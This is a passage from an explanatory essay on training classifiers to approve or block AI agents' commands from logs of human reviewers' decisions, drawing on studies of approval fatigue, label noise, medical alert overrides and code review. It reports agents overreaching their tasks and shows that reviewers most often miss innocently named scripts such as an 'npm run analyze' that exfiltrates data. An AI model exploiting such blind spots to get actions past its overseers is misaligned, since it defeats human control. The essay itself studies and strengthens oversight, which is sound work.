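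A gatekeeper couldn't learn that difference from the log alone, because all 100 entries have the same decision.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed counting a report as self-knowledge only if it was more accurate than an observer's guess. A company could apply this test by having colleagues or a language model write reasons for a sample of entries after seeing only the action and the decision. If those reasons predicted the results of a careful second review as well as the reviewers' own reasons did, the company would be gaining nothing from asking its reviewers for reasons.

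A post-hoc reason can still be useful if its claims are true and somebody can check them. "We can regenerate them" can be checked, because an engineer can look for the job that made the files and try to rebuild them. If that works, it doesn't matter what the reviewer was thinking. The stated reason may even be a better standard than the real one. If the reviewer approved the command to get back to other work, a gatekeeper should learn to check whether the files are replaceable rather than to approve commands quickly.

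However, the approval itself is weaker evidence if the engineer added the reason afterwards, because they might have approved without believing the files were replaceable. In that case, only the later check counts. If the engineer relied on that belief, they would have refused without it, so the approval is some evidence that the files are replaceable. The claim also has to be relevant. "These files are old" could be true and easy to verify even if the company still needs the files.

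### How to get better reasons

An approval form could require a reason before it enables the "approve" button. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI agents, and people could still decide as soon as they read the command and write a justification afterward. The requirement could plausibly help, though, because Ericsson and Simon found that making people describe things they wouldn't otherwise attend to changes how they think. That is a problem for psychologists studying ordinary thinking, but it would be useful here if it made the engineer question how they know the files can be regenerated.

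The questions on the form may matter more than when people answer them. In *A first person access*, researchers repeated the choice blindness experiment, but for some choices an expert interviewer helped participants describe how they had made them. With this help, participants detected the swap in 80% of cases, compared with about 20% without help in the earlier research.

No company can provide an interviewer for every deletion, but a form could replace "Why did you approve this?" with "What recreates these files, and when did it last run?" An engineer can answer the first question with a plausible theory, but answering the second requires knowing or looking up a fact that someone else can verify.

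The form should avoid suggesting the answer, since people can easily say yes to "Is there a backup?" without thinking. Ericsson and Simon similarly argue that people who agree that they used intermediate goals to solve a problem may be guessing, while those who can immediately name relevant goals probably remember them. The company should also store the wording of the question with each reason. Tan observes that some researchers ask annotators for the most important words and others for all the relevant words, and the answers aren't interchangeable.

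Making reviewers answer for their decisions can improve judgement too, but only under fairly narrow conditions. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments and found that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their decisions. People who know the audience's view tend to adopt it, and those who learn that they are accountable only after committing themselves tend to defend what they have already done.

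Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, studied people doing a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants made fewer errors if the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The errors included missing problems the aid hadn't flagged and following its advice when more reliable information contradicted it. An engineer who trusts an agent's description of a folder without looking inside risks a similar mistake. Accountability also helped in a trial outside the laboratory, where doctors prescribed fewer unnecessary antibiotics when they had to write a justification in the patient's record.

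These are improvements in decisions, but the reasons people write may not become more faithful, because writing for an audience gives them a motive to choose the reason that looks best.

Putting the reviewer's name on each log entry, as AWS recommends, creates some accountability, but not necessarily the right kind. If reviewers know that their manager mainly wants the agent to keep working, they have an incentive to approve and write an acceptable reason. A company would come closer to Lerner and Tetlock's conditions by telling reviewers in advance that an engineer from another team will check a random sample of their reasons against the server.

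## What does a model learn from approvals given without attention?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting work, according to Anthropic. Some gap is natural, since most commands are routine and a plan gives people more to disagree with. But Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands by reflex. This would be approval fatigue, a decline in attention from answering many prompts, similar to doctors dismissing medical alerts out of habit. A gatekeeper trained on an approval log would learn from any reflexive approvals along with the careful ones.

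### How often people miss a dangerous command

In 2026, Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command, using 1,053 professional testers whom a research vendor had recruited for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run either way.

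The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Working developers might do better than the testers, who had no code of their own to lose and, as paid participants, may have assumed that the study's organisers wouldn't let them cause real damage. The fall from 17% to 5% could also partly reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt, because people who click through quickly get there sooner. Anthropic, which sells the classifier, published the results when it made auto mode the default and did not report a false block rate for either the testers or the classifier in this experiment. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, found the fatigue entirely believable but pointed out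 that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

The published counts also show that testers did worse on the commands that auto mode's classifier got wrong. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. Testers therefore caught 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked, about 15%, but only six of the 116 that it missed, about 5%.

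People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. They saw few prompts, all written in plain language, and overreach was common. Their attention still varied with the action. They approved an unrequested call to the airport 88.2% of the time, but an unrequested public post about the trip only 20.6%.

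Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to prevent bad approvals. Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules beforehand, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. When asked about an overreaching action, this group approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the people who saw every prompt. The groups aren't directly comparable, because each person's rules determined which actions they saw, but the result suggests that fatigue is only one reason for bad approvals.

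Developers describe the same habits in their own work. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approve requests by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests became familiar. The researchers conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than preference, and that software shouldn't treat them as evidence of what a user wants in future. These findings rely on volunteers' reports about themselves, and people probably understate their carelessness.

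A company can't easily avoid the problem by choosing its most careful engineers. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of an agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't.

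### A perfect copy of the log

Suppose a log contains 10,000 requests, of which 50 (an assumed figure) are dangerous. Suppose also that reviewers catch dangerous actions as often as Anthropic's testers did and approve 97% of all requests, as Claude Code users do.

| Logged decision | Dangerous actions | Safe actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 43 | 9,657 |
| Denied | 7 | 293 |
| Share denied | 14% | 3% |

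A model that fit this log perfectly would distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones, predicting a 14% chance of denial for the dangerous ones and 3% for the safe ones. If it blocked only requests with a predicted chance of denial above 50%, it would approve all 10,000. It would agree with the log 97% of the time but have a recall of zero.

A bigger log wouldn't help, because even ten million requests would only let the model estimate the same 14% more precisely. The denials also give the model few good examples, since only seven of the 300 concern dangerous actions. In the other 293, the reviewer may have wanted a different approach or misread a harmless command.

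This result depends on most reviewers making the same mistake. When most of them judge an action correctly, a model that learns the majority's decision can do better than the average reviewer. For each of six of the seven overreaching actions in Yan's experiment, more than half of the participants who reviewed actions individually chose to block it. A model that learned those majority decisions would block six of the seven, or 86%, while the average participant blocked 59.6%.

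The same would happen with decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 of these decisions in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The average player missed a third of the threats, but at least 34 of the game's 37 threatening commands were each denied by most players. A model trained on those decisions would learn the majority's choice on each command, which would make it a far better gatekeeper than the typical player.

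But about a third of the commands in the game were threats, and the players were looking for them. In ordinary work, threats are rare and people are trying to finish something else. If most reviewers in that setting approve a dangerous command, the model learns to approve it every time, including when an alert reviewer would have stopped it.

### Lowering the threshold

A developer could instead block any action with a predicted chance of denial above, say, 8%. In the example, this would stop all 50 dangerous actions and none of the safe ones, even though reviewers approved 43 of the 50. The log is still useful because reviewers denied dangerous actions more often than safe ones.

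The theory of label noise, which studies training data whose recorded labels differ from the correct ones, explains when this works. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derive the relationship between true and recorded labels. Let *p* be the probability that an action is dangerous, *m* the chance that a reviewer approves a dangerous action, and *f* the chance that a reviewer denies a safe one. The probability of a logged denial is then:

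*q* = (1 − *m*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)

With *m* at 86.4% and *f* at 3%, this becomes *q* = 0.03 + 0.106*p*. As *p* rises from 0 to 1, *q* rises steadily from 3% to 13.6%. The model therefore ranks actions in the right order even though its probabilities are far too low, and the developer can correct them by solving for *p*:

*p* = (*q* − 0.03) / 0.106

A predicted denial rate of 8.3% means the action has a 50% chance of being dangerous, so an 8.3% threshold is equivalent to a 50% threshold with perfect labels.

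Menon and colleagues also prove that the 50% threshold needs no correction under two conditions. For any given action, reviewers must be equally likely to make a mistake whether it is dangerous or safe, and they must be wrong less than half the time. Approvals given without attention violate both conditions, since reviewers in the example miss 86% of dangerous actions but deny only 3% of safe ones.

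The correction requires values for *m* and *f*, which the developer can't read from the log. To estimate them, someone has to plant dangerous prompts, as Anthropic did, or carefully review a sample of past decisions again. Using the wrong correction can also make safe actions look dangerous. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys methods for data in which only some of the cases of interest are labeled and the status of every other case is unknown. A developer might apply these methods by treating denied actions as known dangers and approved ones as unknown. If reviewers are equally likely to catch any dangerous action, the usual correction is to divide the predicted denial rate by the catch rate. But this assumes that every denied action was dangerous. With the numbers above, a safe action's 3% chance of denial would become a 22% estimated chance of being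 dangerous (0.03/0.136), and the gatekeeper would treat ordinary commands as serious risks. Menon and colleagues' formula avoids this by subtracting the 3% first.

Lowering the threshold also becomes much harder when a false approval would be very harmful. For the sample deletion of `/srv/builds/archive`, the gatekeeper should block the command if the chance of danger is above about one in 2,000. On the log's scale, that threshold is a denial rate of 3.005%, compared with 3% for completely safe actions. Random variation in the model's estimate would be at least as large as that difference until the log held about ten million decisions on similar actions. The ranking is still correct in theory, but the gatekeeper couldn't use it to make this decision.

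### When people approve opaque commands most readily

In Wauters's game, inattention affected some dangerous actions more than others, whereas all of the above assumes an equal effect. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as deleting every file on the computer, but 35.0% of commands that went beyond the agent's task, such as reading the file that stores cloud passwords. They missed `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time, more than any other threat.

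That command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, the script sent data to an outside server. The game displayed the script just above the prompt, but players apparently trusted the familiar name. Some harmless commands looked much more dangerous to them.

| Command | Purpose in the game | Players who denied it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `npm config set registry` | Use the company's own source of software packages | 59% |
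| `rm -rf dist/` | Clear old build output | 45% |
| `kill $(lsof -t -i:3000)` | Stop a program that is occupying a network port | 43% |
| `npm run analyze` | Send data to an outside server | 35% |

Only the last command is a threat, and players denied it least often. A model that reproduces these rates would rank the data theft as safer than clearing old build output, and any threshold low enough to block the theft would also block the three harmless commands. The correction in the previous formula no longer works, because *m* and *f* differ between commands.

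Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking can stay correct even when people make somewhat more mistakes on some cases than on others. The main requirement is that they make the most mistakes on borderline cases and the fewest on clear ones, which seems reasonable for someone sorting blurry pictures of digits. A malicious script with an innocent name doesn't fit this pattern, because it is a clear case to anyone who reads it, but people approve it without reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes the same difficulty with `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that can run any code hidden in the file.

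Denials therefore tend to cluster on the most obvious dangers. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) describes this kind of bias as common in partly labelled data, and shows that a classifier improves if its training allows for the bias, even when nobody knows its exact cause. A developer could do this by estimating how often reviewers miss a danger in each kind of command. But the gatekeeper would still mostly learn from the denials to recognise commands like `rm -rf /`, which a fixed rule could block anyway.

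According to *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024), correction is impossible when the chance that a case gets a label depends on something absent from the data. Suppose agents usually deploy software at the end of a session, when the reviewer is tired. If the log doesn't record how many prompts came before, a low denial rate for deployments could mean that they are safe or that the reviewer wasn't reading the prompts. Recording the prompt count would help, but a reviewer can also be tired for reasons that no log records.

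### What written reasons can add

Reasons for denials may be more useful than reasons for approvals. Only seven of the 300 denials in the example were of dangerous actions, and written reasons could help a developer find them. "Use the staging branch instead" is a preference about how to do the work, whereas "this folder has the only copies of the installers" describes a danger. The rejection categories that Microsoft's design requires could serve the same purpose.

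If the developer sorted the denials perfectly and kept only those about danger, *f* would fall from 3% to zero. The chance of a logged denial would then be *q* = 0.136*p*, so any such denial would be informative. To detect a risk of one in 2,000, the model would need about 15,000 decisions on similar actions instead of ten million. Mistakes in real sorting would raise that figure, and sorting wouldn't help with dangers that every reviewer misses. The gain is still large, and reviewers already have some motive to write down their reasons, because a denial usually has to tell the agent what to do differently.

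The reason given for an approval is useful mainly as a clue to how carefully the reviewer decided. A reviewer who writes "looks fine" for 40 different commands in an afternoon has probably stopped reading them. A reason that repeats the agent's description is also suspicious, since the reviewer could have written it without looking at the command. Wu, Wermke and colleagues used similar clues to screen survey responses. They counted identical open-ended answers of at least 50 characters as duplicates and threw out one response partly because it included an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:", which looks like language model output.

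Such a rule could flag honest rationales in an approval log. "Old build files, we can regenerate them" is only 39 characters long, but an engineer who deletes old builds every week could honestly write it every time. A rationale repeated across very different actions is better evidence of carelessness than one repeated across similar actions.

If the developer leaves the boilerplate reasons in the training data, a gatekeeper trained on them learns to write boilerplate too. If reviewers approved the 43 dangerous actions with reasons like "routine cleanup", the gatekeeper would give the same reasons for approving them. That could be worse than giving no reason, because anyone checking its work would find a plausible explanation beside each false approval.

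### Filtering out careless approvals

To keep the 50% threshold, a developer has to change the balance of the training data. In the example, dangerous actions received seven denials and 43 approvals, so even a filter that kept every denial would have to remove at least 37 of the approvals to make denials the majority.

A filter is useful only if it removes careless approvals at a higher rate than careful ones. If the developer deleted 85% of all approvals at random, the denial rate would rise to 51% for dangerous actions and 17% for safe ones, and a 50% threshold would then separate them. But keeping the full log and lowering the threshold to 13% would have exactly the same effect. Filters based on most of the available clues to carelessness also remove something else.

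**Reading time.** The engineer in the sample entry took only six seconds, but that may not show inattention, because people get faster at a task as they learn it. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that this learning phase lasts about 25 tweets for people labelling tweets. A fixed cut-off could therefore remove an approval from an engineer who knows the server well and keep one from a newcomer who read slowly and guessed.

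Wu, Wermke and colleagues derived their cut-off from the data by fitting two overlapping distributions, one for fast responses and one for slow ones. They set it at about 13 minutes, where a response was equally likely to belong to either. This removed 251 of the 379 remaining responses from people recruited through social media and referrals. The time screening removed nobody recruited through Prolific, because they had all passed an earlier threshold of 12 minutes. The fast responses may well have been worthless, but the filter also changed whose answers were left. A similar filter on an approval log could remove most decisions from one team or one type of work.

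A long wait before approval doesn't prove that the reviewer was careful, either. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. From the earlier half of each person's record to the later half, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. But reviewers wrote 28% fewer words of comment per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The researchers think the code waited longer for review and reviewers spent less time inspecting it.

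The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals, and a satisfied reviewer naturally has less to write. Either way, the hours in the record don't measure time spent reading. The interval that AWS recommends recording, from notification to response, has the same weakness, because a reviewer who goes to lunch and then approves a command unread would pass any minimum time. The software would need to record how long the command was on the screen, and even that can't show whether the reviewer understood it. Long, opaque commands could meet a minimum screen time most easily, because people puzzle over them before they give up and approve.

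In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so a model trained only on early decisions would still approve everything at a 50% threshold. People may not make their best decisions on the first few prompts, either. Players in Wauters's game improved over the first couple of commands and got worse towards the end, although they were also under time pressure by then.

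The larger problem with dropping late decisions is that an agent's actions change as it works. It may begin by reading files and installing packages, and finish by deleting temporary files and publishing its changes. Without the late decisions, the gatekeeper loses many of its examples of the actions that can do the most damage. It would be safer for the developer to keep the late decisions and give them less weight, or to ask a fresh reviewer to check a sample of them.

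Long runs of identical decisions are another possible sign of fatigue. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found that three annotators labelling the sentiment of texts produced longer runs of identical labels in later batches, two of them especially, and that their agreement fell most steeply in the same batches. The study treats five identical labels in a row as a conservative warning sign. In a log with 97% approvals, however, even an attentive reviewer would approve about 32 actions in a row between denials, so a rule that removed runs of five or more would remove nearly the whole log.

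The developer could filter for specificity by keeping only approvals whose reason contains a checkable fact, such as the name of the job that recreates the files. This is probably the best of the three filters, because such facts are hard to guess. But approvals from people who write easily will pass more often, and reviewers can paste in specific-sounding text from the agent or another language model.

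The filter would also remove most approvals of routine actions, because reviewers have little to say about something like running a project's tests. The remaining approvals would mostly concern unusual actions that a reviewer felt the need to defend. A gatekeeper trained on them might block ordinary commands because its training data contained so few. To limit this, the developer could apply the filter only within groups of similar actions, and require a specific reason for a deletion but not for a test run. If almost no approvals in a group pass the filter, as may happen with opaque scripts, the gatekeeper should escalate those actions to a person who has time to read them.

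## What have medicine and code review found in their own logged reasons?

Hospitals and software projects were recording people's reasons long before there were AI agents to supervise. When a doctor enters a prescription on a computer, software checks it against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and shows a prescribing alert if it finds a possible problem. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert. Many systems then ask for an override reason, which the doctor picks from a list or types in. In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change and comments on what needs fixing before the change goes into the program. Researchers have trained models on both kinds of record.

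Overriding an alert resembles approving an agent's action, because in both cases a person lets a questionable action go ahead. But the doctor chose the prescription and presumably had a reason for it before the alert appeared, while the engineer in the sample log entry had to judge a command that an agent had written. The reasons logged for approvals may therefore be even less informative than the medical ones.

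### What doctors give as reasons

*Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts* (2007) covers 291,890 overrides from one year at six US Department of Veterans Affairs medical centres. The researchers sorted the reasons into 14 categories and rated whether each would help the pharmacist checking the prescription judge the danger to the patient. Only 20% of the reasons for overriding alerts about critical interactions were rated as helpful. The software required a reason for overriding these alerts, yet 53% of the responses were "no reason provided".

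People can usually fill in a required field without giving a real reason. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that users at two hospitals in Saudi Arabia typed a reason for fewer than 0.5% of alert overrides, and 68% of what they typed was meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". A developer could easily filter out those entries, but the menu choices are a bigger problem. For 43.3% of overrides, users picked "physician approved override", which looks like valid data but only repeats the decision, so a model trained to write that reason would learn nothing about drugs.

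*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) collected a year of override reasons that doctors chose from menus at ten US healthcare organisations. The doctors saw 3.1 million drug interaction alerts and overrode 91% of them. The menus contained 177 different reasons in total, with three at one site and 100 at another. Half of the 177 had nothing to do with drug interactions, mostly because sites used a single menu for every type of alert. Doctors still chose these irrelevant reasons, which included "Patient is NOT pregnant", 84,911 times.

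Those choices make up about 4% of the overrides that had a reason. The real share of careless choices is probably higher, since someone who clicks at random will often pick a reason that happens to fit. The irrelevant options accidentally tested attention. A company could deliberately include one in its approval form, although reviewers who noticed might resent it. The company should at least use separate menus for file deletions, payments and network requests.

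Doctors may also be writing for a different reader. Wright and colleagues say one common purpose of override reasons is to show that the doctor knew about the risk, in case of harm or a malpractice claim. "Benefit outweighs risk" serves that purpose well but gives a model very little to learn from. It is also one of the recurring phrases in the 23 studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

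Typed reasons are better when colleagues can see them, but they are still short. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* examined alerts in Chicago that told doctors their justification would appear in the patient's record. Doctors wrote one in 64% of cases, and in the rest, they let the record show that they had given none. The 560 justifications averaged 28.7 characters. Three physicians rated whether each justification showed that the decision was medically appropriate, and for 65% they couldn't tell.

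The physicians saw only the text of the justification, without the rest of the patient's record. This put the doctors who wrote the justifications at a disadvantage, since they may have had good reasons that were obvious from the record, but it is a fair test of what a model could learn from the text alone.

### Checking whether the reasons were true

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked patients' records to see what happened after clinicians overrode alerts. The 36 primary care practices they studied used software that had already been adjusted to reduce false alarms. They took eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, 496 in total, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The rest put patients at risk of problems such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. Because the sample came from the heaviest overriders,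 the figure may not apply to a typical clinician.

The 68.2% also depends partly on the reasons clinicians gave. The researchers first screened each drug combination for danger, but for some reasons they went on to review the patient's record. The published counts imply that the screening classed as appropriate all 78 overrides with the reason "patient has already tolerated combination", and all 80 where the clinician chose "other" without explanation. Nearly half (146 of 302) of the overrides justified by a promise to monitor the patient or adjust the dose were judged inappropriate. A developer who used these judgements as the correct answers would be training partly on the clinicians' own justifications.

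For the appropriate overrides, a pharmacist then checked whether the clinicians had done what they said. Of 121 who said they would monitor the patient as recommended, only 43 (35.5%) did. Of 35 who said they would adjust the dose, 21 (60%) did. The claim that a patient had already tolerated both drugs was more reliable, passing the researchers' test in 63 of 78 cases (80.8%).

Promises are among the most common reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts. In Wright and colleagues' data, "will monitor or take precautions" made up about 40% of all reasons given. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a 2025 study of an alert about blood pressure in kidney disease, 661 of 742 overrides came with a promise, such as to repeat the measurement or look at the patient's chart.

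A promise can be the real reason for a decision and still be useless as training data. The doctor may have overridden the alert only because they sincerely intended to order the blood test. If the test never happens, the override was unsafe for a reason nobody recorded. An engineer who approves a deletion with "I'll check the backup afterwards" creates the same problem. A gatekeeper trained on that entry would learn to approve the deletion, even though the check was supposed to make it safe.

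### Overriding as a habit

*Alert override as a habitual behavior (2017)* proposes that doctors who get too many alerts develop a habit of overriding them, triggered by something in their surroundings and repeated with little conscious intention. The paper argues that hospitals misread their own override rates because they usually take a high rate as a sign that the alerts are irrelevant, which assumes that doctors read them and disagreed.

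A habit would be harder to fix than tiredness. A tired reviewer recovers after a break, but one who has learned to dismiss a certain kind of window may keep doing so even when rested. Entering a reason could also become part of the habit, as another click needed to reach the next screen.

Habit can't be the whole explanation. Clinicians in the practices Slight and colleagues studied overrode 60% of comparable alerts, compared with 91% at the ten sites in the later study. The first group may have paid more attention because their software had fewer false alarms, although the hospitals differed in other ways. Doctors are also often right to override. Wright and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients rarely came to harm even after doctors overrode the most serious alerts. So a log with 91% overrides could contain mostly good decisions, made for good reasons, even if the doctors weren't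 reading the alerts.

### Requiring a justification

If people approve by habit, having to give a reason might interrupt them. That may be why doctors in a randomised trial by Meeker and colleagues (2016) prescribed fewer unnecessary antibiotics when they had to write a justification that others could see.

The effect depended on keeping the requirement in place. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* reports that over the 12 months after the trial ended, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among doctors who no longer had to justify themselves, while it fell from about 14% to 12% in the control clinics. The gap between the groups shrank from eight percentage points to two. Evidently, the doctors either had not learned a lasting rule about antibiotics or had stopped applying it once they no longer had to give reasons.

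A smaller pilot trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found no significant effect from requiring written justifications when doctors prescribed antibiotics for infections that don't call for them. Among doctors who had to write justifications, the prescribing rate for these infections fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but it also fell among doctors who didn't have to. All the doctors had completed a training module beforehand, which may explain some of the fall. A company running a similar test without a comparison group could easily credit the fall to the written justifications.

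These trials measured what doctors prescribed, not whether a model could learn from the justifications. They suggest that people can make better decisions when they are required to give a visible justification, so a developer should record whether that requirement applied to each log entry. If a company drops the requirement once its gatekeeper is running, its reviewers might also become less careful with the difficult cases the gatekeeper still sends them.

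### What angry comments revealed

The most useful override reasons in this literature are the rude ones. A student at a Boston hospital group noticed that some comments expressed strong frustration with the alerts, and Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) followed this up in *Cranky comments*. They took the 120 alert rules with at least ten comments each, read 4,868 of the comments, and compared each rule's stated logic with patients' records. Of these rules, 62 were broken, meaning that the alert had appeared at least once when it shouldn't have under the rule's stated logic. Another 13 ignored something important in the record.

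One rule was meant to recommend a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients who weren't taking one. Doctors responded with comments such as "He is on beta blocker!" and "you are stupid". The patients were in fact taking carvedilol, a beta blocker, but the hospital's database listed it under a slightly different drug class, which the rule didn't cover. Another alert warned of low potassium whenever the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number. After the hospital fixed that rule, the alert went from appearing 977 times a week to 474.

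The team also tried to find the faulty rules automatically. The table shows how many of the 20 highest-ranked rules had a fault. A random ranking would have put about 12 faulty rules in the top 20, because most of the rules were faulty.

| How the researchers ranked the rules | Faulty rules in the top 20 |
| --- | --- |
| Share of alerts that received a comment | 8 |
| Share of comments containing words or punctuation that suggest annoyance | 16 |
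| Share of comments flagged by a trained classifier | 17 |

The classifier needed a hand-labeled sample of comments, and it found only one more faulty rule than a list of angry words did. The hospital group dropped the classifier and now emails the staff who maintain the alerts the previous day's comments, with the cranky ones highlighted.

Comments averaging 25 characters were enough here because the staff used them only to decide where to look, then checked the patient's record to see whether the doctor was right. The staff also corrected the rule for everyone, so one good complaint could prevent hundreds of pointless alerts. Even a comment like "You are stupid" is a reasonable prompt to check the software, though it would be a terrible target for a generative reward model.

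In a larger system, it is difficult to read every comment. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center wrote 85,886 in a year. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, asked two physicians and GPT-4 to summarise 3,919 of them, covering eight alerts. Five experts, who did not know who had written each summary, rated GPT-4's as more complete (3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the physicians') and about as clear and accurate. GPT-4 is now an old model, so summarising an approval log should not be an obstacle, but somebody still has to find out which complaints are correct.

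### Models trained on doctors' responses

Other researchers have used the log to predict what a doctor will do, which is closer to training a gatekeeper. In *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (2020), Poly, Islam and colleagues trained five types of model to predict whether a doctor would accept or reject an alert. Their data came from 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts at a teaching hospital in Taiwan, and the inputs were mainly the drug, the diagnosis, the department and the doctor's identity.

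The best model, a neural network, was right about 85% of the time. Given one accepted alert and one rejected alert, both chosen at random, it would rank the accepted one as more likely to be accepted 94% of the time. The researchers propose showing an alert only when the model predicts that the doctor will accept it. Otherwise the software would show nothing or a less intrusive message, and the doctor would get a weekly email listing the alerts.

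That 85% measures agreement with doctors. The study didn't check whether the rejected alerts were wrong or whether any patients were harmed. Using the doctor's identity makes this more worrying, because two doctors could write the same risky prescription and only the one who usually heeds warnings would get one. Slight and colleagues found that clinicians who usually ignore warnings were wrong in about a third of their overrides, so they may need the alerts most.

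Poly and colleagues left the doctors' typed reasons out of their model and suggest that including them could have improved it. But the reasons couldn't have been an ordinary input, because a reason for overriding an alert reveals that the doctor overrode it.

In *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020) went further and put a model into use. Their hospital system in New York reminded doctors to offer patients the shingles vaccine, but doctors ignored most of the reminders. The model learned from two years of responses to predict whether a doctor would react to a reminder, and hid the half with the lowest predicted chance of a reaction. In a test on past data, doctors had ignored 99.77% of the reminders it would have hidden.

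The researchers then switched the model on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks. The figures are weekly averages.

| | Model off | Model on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reminders shown | 6,123.7 | 3,541.0 |
| Reminders that doctors responded to | 1,162.3 | 1,118.3 |
| Vaccines ordered | 331.3 | 326.3 |

Doctors saw 42.2% fewer reminders and ordered almost as many vaccines. This is better evidence than agreement with past responses, because the purpose of the reminders is to get vaccines ordered. But each condition ran for only three weeks, and orders varied so much between the weeks with the model on that the trial can't rule out a 10% drop in orders.

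It also can't show which patients missed out, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, nobody can measure how a doctor would have responded to a reminder that never appeared. Doctors' response rates ranged from 0% to 92%, and the model relied most on a doctor's own history when deciding whether to hide a reminder. Whether a reminder appeared for a patient could therefore depend on which doctor they had, even though the virus affects patients regardless of their doctor. The researchers saw no change in which doctors responded and inferred that the mix of patients hadn't changed either, but they left that for a later study to confirm.

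Neither study measured harm. Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020) examined adverse drug events, as well as whether the overrides were appropriate, in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*. But if harm is rare even after serious overrides, a trial needs many cases to detect an increase. Harm can also be delayed, since a missed shingles vaccine might not matter for years.

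The field doesn't seem to have progressed much since. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, reports that single-site studies have found it feasible for models to learn individual doctors' responses. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a January 2026 study, identifies false alerts from recorded evidence that the patient tolerates the drug. This approach seems more promising because the evidence concerns the patient, whereas an override might reflect only the doctor's mood. For the sample deletion, the equivalent would be a record that someone had already rebuilt the folder successfully.

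### Comments on code

Code review produces better training data in one respect. A reviewer writes to a colleague who has to act on the comment, so the comment has to make sense to someone else. The colleague's revised code then shows how they understood it, whereas an approved command doesn't show how anyone understood the reason for approving it.

Researchers have assembled datasets with more than 100,000 of these exchanges and used them to train two kinds of model. One reads new code and writes the comment a reviewer would make. The other reads the code and a comment, and makes the requested change. For *Code Review Automation*, Tufano, Dabić and colleagues (2024) spent about 105 hours inspecting 2,291 outputs from three such systems. They found that about a quarter of the instances resulted from errors in extracting the data. Such an error might, for example, pair a comment with code it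 doesn't refer to.

These datasets supply both the training examples and the test questions, so the errors harm both training and evaluation. If a quarter of the test questions have a wrong answer on record, a model that always gave the right answer would score about 75%, and a developer might spend months trying to improve it. An approval log could have the same fault if the software attached a rationale to the wrong action, which could easily happen when an agent asks for several permissions at once.

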